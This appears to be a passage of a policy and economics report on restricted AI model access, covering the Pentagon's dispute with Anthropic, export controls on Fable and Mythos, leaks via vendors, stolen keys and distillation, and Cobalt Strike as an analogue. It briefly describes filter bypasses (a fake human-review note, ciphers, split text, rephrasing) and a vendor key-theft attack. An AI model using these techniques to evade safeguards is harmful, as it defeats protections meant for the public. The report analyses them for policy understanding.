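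The judges in Washington were interpreting a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Two of the three accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions" but held that the law doesn't require bad ones. Anthropic said it had no remote way to switch the model off. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use a model that never changes.

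That reasoning could apply to any AI company, because they all retrain their models and nearly all build refusals into them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the military cannot use Claude, and contractors can use it for everything except Pentagon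 work.

### What the dispute cost

By June 15 the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). It said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider." The move took less than four months, so the lead that Anthropic's models had on classified networks gave the company little bargaining power. Anthropic even offered to supply its models at nominal cost during the transition.

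Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is suing over the designation, so it has reason to describe the damage as large. The full $200 million contract was worth a little more than one day of the company's revenue from July to September, so nearly all of a loss of billions must come from other customers, such as contractors who didn't want to run two AI systems. Revenue still more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, so the company could evidently afford the dispute.

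The appeals court took a similar view in April when it refused to suspend the label. It weighed national security against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Governments also tend to pay less than other customers. California's state and local agencies get Claude at half price, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Such a buyer adds revenue but makes the premium $p$ negative in the formula for the remaining cost of restraint.

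### Who gets a model first

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order instructing several agencies to design a voluntary framework that gives the government a part in choosing AI developers' customers. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select.

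An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Even a 30-day delay matters in a market where rivals match a model within weeks. But a developer can give the government access while finishing its own tests, so the review may delay a release by less than that.

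The government could also widen access. The order tells the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Vetting tends to leave these organizations out. In Anthropic's cybersecurity program, the government already helps review applicants for the top tier.

OpenAI was the first company affected by the change. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. OpenAI didn't believe that this process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.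 The delay lasted only 12 days, but it applied to a general product that OpenAI had considered ready for the public.

Government testers get more access to the models than any trusted partner. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute versions of its models with every level of protection, including none. It also gave them details of how the filters worked and live access to the filters' scores. A tester could first learn what an unprotected model would say, then look for ways to get the same answer from a protected one.

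The testers found that they could bypass the filter by adding a false note saying a human had reviewed the request. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. One of their universal jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. The governments' unpaid testing made the public restriction harder to evade. It also gives more people access to unprotected versions, which is presumably why the June order calls for protections against careless or disloyal insiders.

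### Whether this amounts to licensing

By its own terms, the June order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that it became a licensing system anyway. His argument rests mainly on timing. Ten days after the White House promised a voluntary program, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to a limited launch at the government's request. Conner thinks OpenAI could hardly have missed what had happened to Anthropic.

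A company doesn't have a real choice if refusing means risking its main product. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of politics, reached much the same conclusion in June. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

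The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it, which makes the arrangement harder to judge. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's testers, though they have since tested OpenAI's newest models with the safeguards off. Conner also raises the possibility that the government could approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election but not the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but without published criteria outsiders couldn't easily tell if it had.

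The administration's defenders can point to the text of the order. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the president could not lawfully have made licensing mandatory without a supporting statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. The administration presents the framework as cooperation with industry on a real security problem. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to write the power into law, with disclosure, time limits and court review.

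"Licensing" describes how the June order works in practice better than it describes the order's text. But a true license would give its holder something to rely on, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company can pass the review, release the model and still receive an export order the following week. Passing could help the company if a victim of misuse sues, since it would be some evidence of reasonable care.

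### Nineteen days off the market

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export." Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

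Anthropic also suspended Mythos, although it had checked each organization that used it. Vetting an organization doesn't establish the citizenship of everyone who works there. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to verify it. Checking every user's passport would raise the cost of vetting and deter more customers, but it would let a company keep serving Americans through another order like this one.

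The Commerce Department cited urgent security concerns. Press reports traced these concerns to researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells rival models. The researchers reportedly got Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question, and took the result to the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would reveal the same information without any trick.

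Dozens of security executives agreed with Anthropic in a letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security. They described the ability as a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed the letter and co-founded the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that people who find a jailbreak usually tell the company and let it fix the problem, and that taking the models away hurts defenders as well as attackers. His argument is strongest for a small flaw that rival models share. It would be weaker for a universal jailbreak of a model with no equal, because an attacker could do serious damage before the company fixed it.

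The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review blog calls export rules a strained fit because the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and a foreigner who can use a model has only potential access to answers it hasn't yet written. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have created the relevant category.

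Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July, saying that other agencies hadn't reviewed it and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 after the bureau evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means that an exported item reaches somebody who shouldn't have it, so the official concern was a leak.

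Anthropic agreed to measures that would make Fable's hacking skills harder to abuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1. It first restored Mythos to a set of US organizations, with the government's approval, although Project Glasswing had members from more than 15 countries.

Nobody has published an estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost, but the quarterly figures allow a rough one. From April to June the company earned about $126 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. Customers could still use older models, so Anthropic lost only the revenue that Fable and Mythos would have added. If they would have added 10%, the loss was about $240 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The loss would have reached $1 billion only if the two models had raised revenue by about 42%. Anthropic had planned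 to include Fable in subscriptions for its first two weeks, so some of the lost use would have brought in no extra money.

The greater damage from the shutdown may have been to customers' trust. A German hospital that builds its records system on Fable now knows that officials in Washington can switch Fable off on a Friday evening. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might drift toward domestic models, though he thought Europe had no real alternative. Restricted models for security work are especially vulnerable to this loss of trust, because customers don't want a defensive tool that could become unavailable during an attack.

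### Which limits government pressure protects

Governments pressed Anthropic in opposite directions in these disputes. The Commerce Department acted because it thought Fable's limits were too weak, and Anthropic strengthened them, while the Defense Department acted because it thought Anthropic's limits were too strict. The illustrative company from the first section had a potential income of 100, a remaining cost of restraint of 4.4 and an expected cost of open release of 5. The table adds invented amounts of pressure to those figures.

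| Situation | Cost of keeping the limit | Expected cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| No government pressure | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| The government wants the limit: dropping it adds a one-in-five chance of losing half the company's income for three months | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| The government opposes the limit: keeping it costs another 2% of ordinary revenue | 6.3 | 5.0 |

On these numbers, a restriction that is only just worthwhile becomes clearly so with government support, but stops being worthwhile if the government is hostile. The support counts only if government orders fall mainly on careless companies, but Fable had broad filters when the government withdrew it, which made some critics suspect retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the episode arbitrary and doubts that the model seriously frightened officials. Still, a gap in the filter reportedly triggered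 the order and the remedy was to tighten it, so a company hoping to avoid another order has more reason to add limits than to remove them.

Government approval can also make a public restriction harder to lift. A company that chose its trusted partners together with federal agencies would take a political risk if it opened the model to everyone without their agreement. Officials could just as easily push for wider access. If they decided that hospitals and utilities needed a model urgently, the company would have trouble insisting on months of vetting.

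Limits on what the government itself may do are much weaker. Anthropic has kept its two prohibitions since February, despite what it says are billions in losses, and has said that no amount of intimidation would change its position. But its exceptional growth has helped it absorb the losses, and its legal purpose allows its board to consider more than profit. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. The Pentagon also has other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal restricts the military's use of Claude more than its use of AI overall.

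Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Nolan also lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the filing.

The pending appeal could change these incentives more than any contract. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a company that openly refuses certain military uses could lose the Pentagon's business but would not face being labeled a security risk, which frightens other customers. If the majority's reading stands, every company that sells a restricted model to the Pentagon will have to consider that its safeguards could count as a security risk.

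## Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview and other ways restricted access fails

Before lifting the export order on Claude Fable and Claude Mythos on June 30, the Commerce Department assessed the risk that unauthorized users would gain access to the models. Unauthorized users had already gained access to a restricted Anthropic model in April.

### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group met on a Discord channel for finding information about unreleased AI models.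 Bloomberg's source said the group used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity work.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's access to an outside vendor's systems with knowledge of how Anthropic had set up earlier models. Some of that knowledge came from a data theft at Mercor, a startup that works on AI training. No report suggests that anyone broke into Anthropic's own systems or those of a Project Glasswing partner. The Next Web blames the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a vendor that held credentials.

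Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond them. Anthropic thus confirmed an investigation but not the access. Its wording suggests that it learned of the problem from reporters, two weeks after it began. The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated that the company had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, which fits the group's account of itself.

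*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who said the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also assumed that China had already obtained the model, but gave no evidence. His point about numbers is sensible, although this leak came through a supplier, not the approved companies he was counting. Anthropic works with a small number of vendors who help develop its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) noted in its headline that the forum group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

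### Five routes out

Who can prevent the next leak depends on whose failure caused the last one.

| Route | Whose failure | Model affected in the best-documented case |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier or insider shares access | The supplier's, and the AI company's for trusting it | Mythos Preview |
| A thief uses a customer's account | The customer's | Ordinary Claude models |
| A customer resells or misuses access | The customer's, and the AI company's for admitting it | Ordinary Claude models |
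| A rival trains a model on the answers | The AI company's, if it misses the fake accounts | Mostly Claude Opus |
| The public version's filter fails | The AI company's | Claude Fable 5 |

The supplier route is the only one publicly known to have given outsiders access to a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public. The cases involving ordinary models still matter because approved customers log in with similar credentials.

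### Suppliers and insiders

Some criminals deliberately seek out restricted models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that used to steal data from hotel-booking companies. In 2026 it tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's keys to several companies' models. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

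An AI company can't simply stop using such suppliers, because outside evaluators find weaknesses in a model before the public does and often need a version with fewer limits to do it. Suppliers can also expose the company's own systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes AI agents that reached those systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, though that case did not involve a leaked model.

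### Stolen customer accounts

In spring 2026 a single French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen Claude keys. The hacker targeted 42 organizations, got inside at least 14, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform that manages political campaigns. In another case, criminals stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

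A criminal can sell a stolen key or use it for computing that someone else pays for. The key also helps hide the criminal, because the activity appears under the owner's name. The French-speaking hacker rotated among keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' ordinary use.

Anthropic reports that the stolen access on sale comes most often from customers who accidentally expose their keys or other login data in public code, apps or websites. Malware on an employee's computer is another source. On August 2, 2026, criminals gave away data from 5,871 infected machines as a free sample. Okta, which sells login systems, examined the data and found 561 session tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 of which had not expired. A session token is data that keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one may need neither the password nor a second login step.

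Session tokens therefore weaken one of Anthropic's main protections for restricted access, the phishing-resistant login it requires from higher-tier security customers. This login stops fake login pages but not the theft of a session that is already open, as Okta, which sells protection against such theft, points out. Tying each session to one device would help, and so would accepting requests only from known internet addresses. OpenAI already restricts addresses for customers who want both GPT-6 Cyber and zero data retention.

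Some victims learn of the theft from their bill. Okta cites one organization that lost nearly $1 million and a software architect who was billed $25,000. But a thief who wants a restricted capability may need to use very little of it. At list price, having Mythos 5.2 read 10 million tokens of code and write 1 million costs $120, which a bank's accounts department probably wouldn't notice.

### Approved customers who resell or misuse access

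No published case shows a member of Glasswing or a similar program reselling a restricted model, but there is a large market in access to unrestricted ones. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found sellers offering subscriptions at 70% to 90% off, using fake sign-ups or hijacked accounts. One group advertised cheap Claude access but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

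Special programs also attract fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) lists the company's programs for education, security research and startups as the most common ways to set up fake accounts. In response, Anthropic tightened its checks on all three. Those programs offered easier terms for ordinary models, so an approved tier with a stronger model gives fraudsters even more reason to try.

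A record of honest work doesn't guarantee that an applicant is honest either. One criminal described in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the criminal had also broken into and extorted. Credit for finding a flaw is one of the strongest pieces of evidence a small testing firm can offer Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program uses user caps, monitoring and a ban on reselling direct access to limit what each approved firm can do, and these measures matter most when vetting has failed.

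Intentions are even harder to judge in biology. Anthropic describes two researchers in state-backed programs who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims. One told Claude to describe the proteins vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's filter targets known weapons that a novice might try to make, so by design it let most of the work through. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for getting around its rules on which countries may use Claude, not for the research.

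The two cases only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that trusted access programs are the only safe way to sell the most advanced biological abilities. Both researchers appear to have had real projects and plausible medical goals, which are much of what applicants to these programs must show. A reviewer would probably have rejected them because of their country, but might well have accepted a similar researcher in an approved country.

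### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a rival copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its files. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids others from distilling Claude and doesn't sell Claude in China.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it named seven companies:

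| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
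| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. Copying has probably grown, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it. The counts also mix different activities. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot returned Claude's answers as if its own model had written them.

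The companies bought much of their access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large pools of fake accounts. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusations, publicly or to reporters, when TechInformed covered them. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, technical records and, in some cases, information from other firms. It hasn't published that evidence in a form outsiders can check. It also has a policy interest in the accusations, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and presented the copying as a reason to keep them.

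Anthropic has seen no attempt to copy Mythos by distillation. Distillers need a huge number of answers from accounts they don't mind losing, and a program that approves named organizations and caps their users offers neither. Even Fable's filters had some effect. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, then gave up and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model because their safeguards were weaker.

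However, Anthropic found that a model trained on another model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when those answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning skill carries over. If that is right, a company that sells a strong public model lets others copy part of a restricted ability, however carefully it chooses the customers for its restricted model. This may help explain why open-weight models from Chinese companies trail the best restricted ones by only six or seven months on hacking tests. Those companies also do their own research, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of their progress comes from copying.

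Filters on a public model can fail too. Amazon's researchers reported in June that Fable's filters could fail, though Anthropic disputed how serious their finding was (Office of Rep. Liccardo).

### After a leak

A company that runs the model on its own servers can cut off an intruder at once. When malware let hackers take over some Claude accounts, Anthropic signed the users out to cancel the stolen sessions, removed their saved payment cards, refunded fraudulent charges and emailed the victims, according to Paubox (2026).

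Anthropic can also trace what an intruder did, if it has the records. It warned victims and the authorities after several of the break-ins described in its September report. Its 30-day retention rule for Mythos began in June, so the rule did not yet apply when the forum group was using the Preview. Under the newer arrangement, large customers hold the logs and receive the alerts. If a thief used a bank's login, Anthropic would depend on the bank to tell it what the thief had done.

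The company can't take back answers the model has already given, so a thief who has saved a working exploit can use it until somebody fixes the flaw. By late May, open-source projects had fixed few of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, so an intruder who found the same flaws in April could still have used most of them a month later.

Copying is even harder to reverse. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's answers to train three versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic can close Alibaba's accounts, but it can't remove what Qwen has learned or make Qwen refuse dangerous requests. If the copier publishes its model's files, it loses control of the model too.

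None of these cases involved theft of Claude's model weights. A thief with the weights could run the model indefinitely with no filter, while the forum group kept only its saved answers once Anthropic cut off its access. These cases support Shevlane's argument for letting people use a tool instead of handing over information, at least for leaks the company knows about.

### Leaks that stay hidden

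The public knows about the April incident because someone showed it to a reporter, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done. Anthropic says it found no misuse of Mythos, but that finding covers only the traffic it was able to examine and recognize.

Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common each route is. It hasn't said how many accounts the hackers took over in the malware case. Okta's sample came from a single batch of stolen data and doesn't identify which tokens, if any, belonged to approved security customers. AI companies have reasons to publicize the attackers they caught and to say little about the ones they missed. The published cases are therefore a minimum, and the real number of leaks is probably well above it.

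### What leaks do to revenue

Each new customer, vendor or cloud partner can bring in money, but also gives intruders another target. Suppose each organization with access has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. With 50 organizations, roughly the size of the first Glasswing group, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%. With 200 it is 87%, and with 2,000 there would be an average of about 20 leaks a year.

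That doesn't mean it should stop at 50. Because the company can close each leak separately, it can weigh customers one at a time. A customer is worth admitting if

$$r > qL$$

where $r$ is the yearly income from the customer, $q$ is the yearly chance of a leak and $L$ is the cost of one. At a 1% chance, a bank that spends $500,000 a year is worth admitting unless a leak would cost more than $50 million. A testing firm that spends $20,000 stops being worth the risk at $2 million. Leaks therefore give companies another reason to favor large customers, even if small ones are just as careful. Large customers may also be riskier, since they have more employees and attract more thieves.

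This test fits vendors less well because they bring in no direct income. Cloud partners do bring in customers, but the proxy networks Anthropic described in February spread fake accounts across outside cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own service.

Leaks also weaken a company's reason to restrict an ability. The illustrative company from the first section pays 4.4 for a restriction with an approved tier and expects open release to cost it 5. If leaks cause more than 12% of the damage that open release would, they add more than 0.6 to the cost of the restriction. The company would then do better to sell the ability to everyone, even though that would harm the public far more than the leaks did.

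The effect on price is less certain. An approved customer that pays extra is buying an advantage over attackers, so it has less reason to pay if attackers are using the same model. But a bank that learns criminals have Mythos also needs it more urgently. Stolen access wouldn't tempt a bank even at a steep discount, so its sellers would mainly attract buyers the company was already turning away.

The April leak did no visible commercial damage. Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing six weeks after Bloomberg's report and finished the quarter with record revenue. The Next Web thought the incident weakened but did not defeat the case for a restricted release, and that it would help officials who argued that Anthropic couldn't control its own tools. The group that gained access said it was only curious. A leak that led to an attack on a hospital would have strained customers' loyalty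 much more.

Fraud makes it harder for a company to decide how strictly to enforce its rules, because some of the people it wants to exclude are paying customers. The customers Anthropic flagged for breaking its rules supplied at least 5% of its revenue, which would be about $850 million in the third quarter. Stricter enforcement costs a company that income immediately, while the leak it prevents might never have been discovered.

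## Cobalt Strike: an attack tool sold only to approved buyers

No company has sold a restricted hacking model for even a year, so the effect of repeated leaks on such a business is still largely guesswork. Cobalt Strike, an older program that security teams use to imitate attackers, offers some evidence. It has been on sale since 2012, and criminals have used pirated copies since the mid-2010s. Its owner, the US security company Fortra, still vets buyers.

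### What Fortra sells, and to whom

Security teams use Cobalt Strike to test whether an organization's defenders notice an intruder and how they respond. Once the team has a way into the network, for example by tricking an employee, the program puts a small hidden agent called Beacon on a computer there. Beacon receives commands from a control server that the team runs, and the team can make Beacon's traffic look like different malware each time. According to Fortra's *Adversary Simulation and Red Team Operations*, Raphael Mudge created the program, Fortra (then called HelpSystems) bought it in 2020, and its users include US government bodies, large businesses and consultancies.

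Fortra can't sell the public a harmless version of Cobalt Strike, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable, because the whole product is secret control of someone else's computer, so it can only choose its buyers. According to Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*, it sells only to "responsible buyers" after a complete vetting, which the US government also requires. Applicants start with a form that doesn't list Fortra's criteria, whereas Anthropic publishes the evidence it accepts.

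Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) adds that buyers must comply with usage restrictions and export controls. US law treats sending software abroad as an export even if nothing physical crosses a border, so Fortra has to know where a buyer is and who will use the program. Because the government requires these checks, Fortra couldn't drop them if they became expensive. Fortra's long history of vetting buyers is therefore only weak evidence that an AI company's voluntary limits will last.

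A new Cobalt Strike license costs at least $3,540 per user per year, a US price for customers who buy it in a bundle with other Fortra products. The bundle with Core Impact Pro, a penetration testing tool, has sold for $15,750 per user per year. The four-person testing firm from the section on Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would pay at least $14,160 a year for Cobalt Strike, enough to buy 118 of the sample jobs on Claude Mythos 5.2. But the license fee is flat, so the firm would pay the same however much it used the program.

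Vetting can also shut out defenders. In Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024), a commentator welcomes police action against illegal copies but criticizes the program's previous owner for restricting purchases by cybersecurity vendors, which write the software that detects intruders. Vendors that couldn't buy a license would have had a harder time studying the tool than criminals with pirated copies.

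### How far it escaped

A cracked copy is one with its license check disabled. Criminals download cracked copies of Cobalt Strike from illegal marketplaces and the dark web, according to the UK's National Crime Agency, which calls the program their "go-to" tool for breaking into networks. The agency says the free training guides and videos for legal versions also help criminals, who need little skill or money to start. The source code has also leaked, so determined users can build their own versions.

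Microsoft recounts that in 2021 attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike to hijack more than 80% of the IT system of Ireland's health service, forcing an organization of over 100,000 people offline. Groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran have also used cracked copies. Export controls can stop Fortra from selling to such groups, but can't stop them from downloading pirated copies.

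The table gives the main published counts. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports the earliest, by the security company Recorded Future.

| What was counted | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Control servers in 2020 (Recorded Future, via TechRadar) | 1,441 of more than 10,000 malware control servers | May include servers run by licensed testers |
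| Devices that attackers tried to infect with cracked copies over two years (Microsoft) | About 1.5 million | Attempts, not infections |
| Ransomware attacks on healthcare organizations, as of 2023 (Microsoft) | More than 68, in over 19 countries | Covers ransomware families linked to cracked copies, so some attacks may not have involved one |
| Illegal servers that investigators flagged in June 2024 (National Crime Agency) | 690 in 27 countries | Only servers that investigators had found |

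Nobody knows how many cracked copies exist, because a copy leaves no public trace until a criminal sets up a control server with it.

### Taking down the servers

Fortra can't delete cracked copies from criminals' computers, so the recovery effort has concentrated on the servers that control them. On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organizations share information about threats, to disrupt the infrastructure behind cracked copies. They then notified internet providers and national computer emergency teams, who helped take servers offline. Beacons that report to a server stop receiving orders when it goes offline. Microsoft and Fortra also made copyright claims, because criminals had altered and reused their code.

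The court order didn't take the software away from anyone. A gang that lost a server could rent another, and Microsoft expected criminals to try to revive their operations.

Police took the same approach in more countries. According to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024), a reposted press release from the EU's police agency, the investigation began in 2021. Security companies scanned for illegal servers and shared almost 1.2 million indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as a suspicious internet address. During one week in June 2024, police in several countries and their private partners flagged 690 internet addresses to 129 internet providers, and by the end of it 593 of them, or 86%, were offline.

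The 86% covers only servers on the investigators' list, not all illegal copies in use, and it doesn't measure how many gangs were back online a month later. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found that police actions against malicious infrastructure often had only a temporary effect.

### What the 80% fall measures

In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains (web addresses that the attackers used). The average time to remove an illegal server after detecting it had dropped to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits much of the faster removal to automation, which identifies the servers and notifies the companies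 that host them.

Fortra gave neither a starting number nor a counting method, and it has an interest in reporting good results. Faster removal could also produce such a fall even if criminals started as many servers as before. If they start 10 servers a day and each runs for 50 days, about 500 are running at any time. If each is removed after 10 days instead, only about 100 are running, which is an 80% fall. Victims would still benefit, because an intruder would have less time to use each server, but the number of criminals using the tool might not have changed.

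Outside evidence supports a decline, but its size is uncertain. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that Beacon was the malware its investigators saw most often for five years in a row, then fell to fourth in 2025. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, drew on more than 500,000 hours of work on real break-ins, so this is better evidence of harm than a count of servers. But Beacon's rank may have fallen because other malware became more common, and the program now in first place was used in a large extortion campaign that year.

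Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) points to a smaller change. Cobalt Strike accounted for just over half of the control servers that the company linked to security testing tools in 2025, down from about two thirds in 2024. The company attributes this partly to a "slight decline" in Cobalt Strike detections and partly to its decision to track more tools. Its count includes servers used lawfully. It also compares 2024 with 2025, while Fortra's two years ended in March 2025. Both results can be right if most of the fall came before 2025 or if licensed testers run many of the remaining servers.

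The program was still in heavy use in 2026. In a September report on the first half of the year, Recorded Future (2026) listed Beacon among the tools it most often linked to attackers' activity after a break-in.

Fortra's figure also leaves out attackers who switched to other tools, so it improves when a gang replaces Cobalt Strike, even though the gang's next victim is no safer. In Recorded Future's count, RedGuard's share rose from about 2% to 5% in 2025, and Supershell's rose from under 0.5% to more than 2%. *Barracuda Hacked Amid Surge in Artex-Powered Cyberattacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Chinese attackers were widely adopting Artex, a penetration-testing framework that uses AI agents, and that the victims included the security company Barracuda. *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) also links Artex to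 spying.

### Why the business survived

Fortra doesn't publish revenue or profit for Cobalt Strike, so the evidence that it's profitable is indirect. HelpSystems bought the program in 2020, when criminals had already been using pirated copies for years. Since July 2024 Fortra has released seven versions, counting the one it announced in December 2026, while also paying for vetting and takedowns. A company probably wouldn't do all this for a product that lost money, although Fortra may also value Cobalt Strike as a way to sell its other tools.

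Fortra's income from Cobalt Strike could be modest. The company serves more than 7,200 organizations across all its products. If a tenth of them each bought five licenses at the lowest advertised price, Cobalt Strike would bring in about $12.7 million a year.

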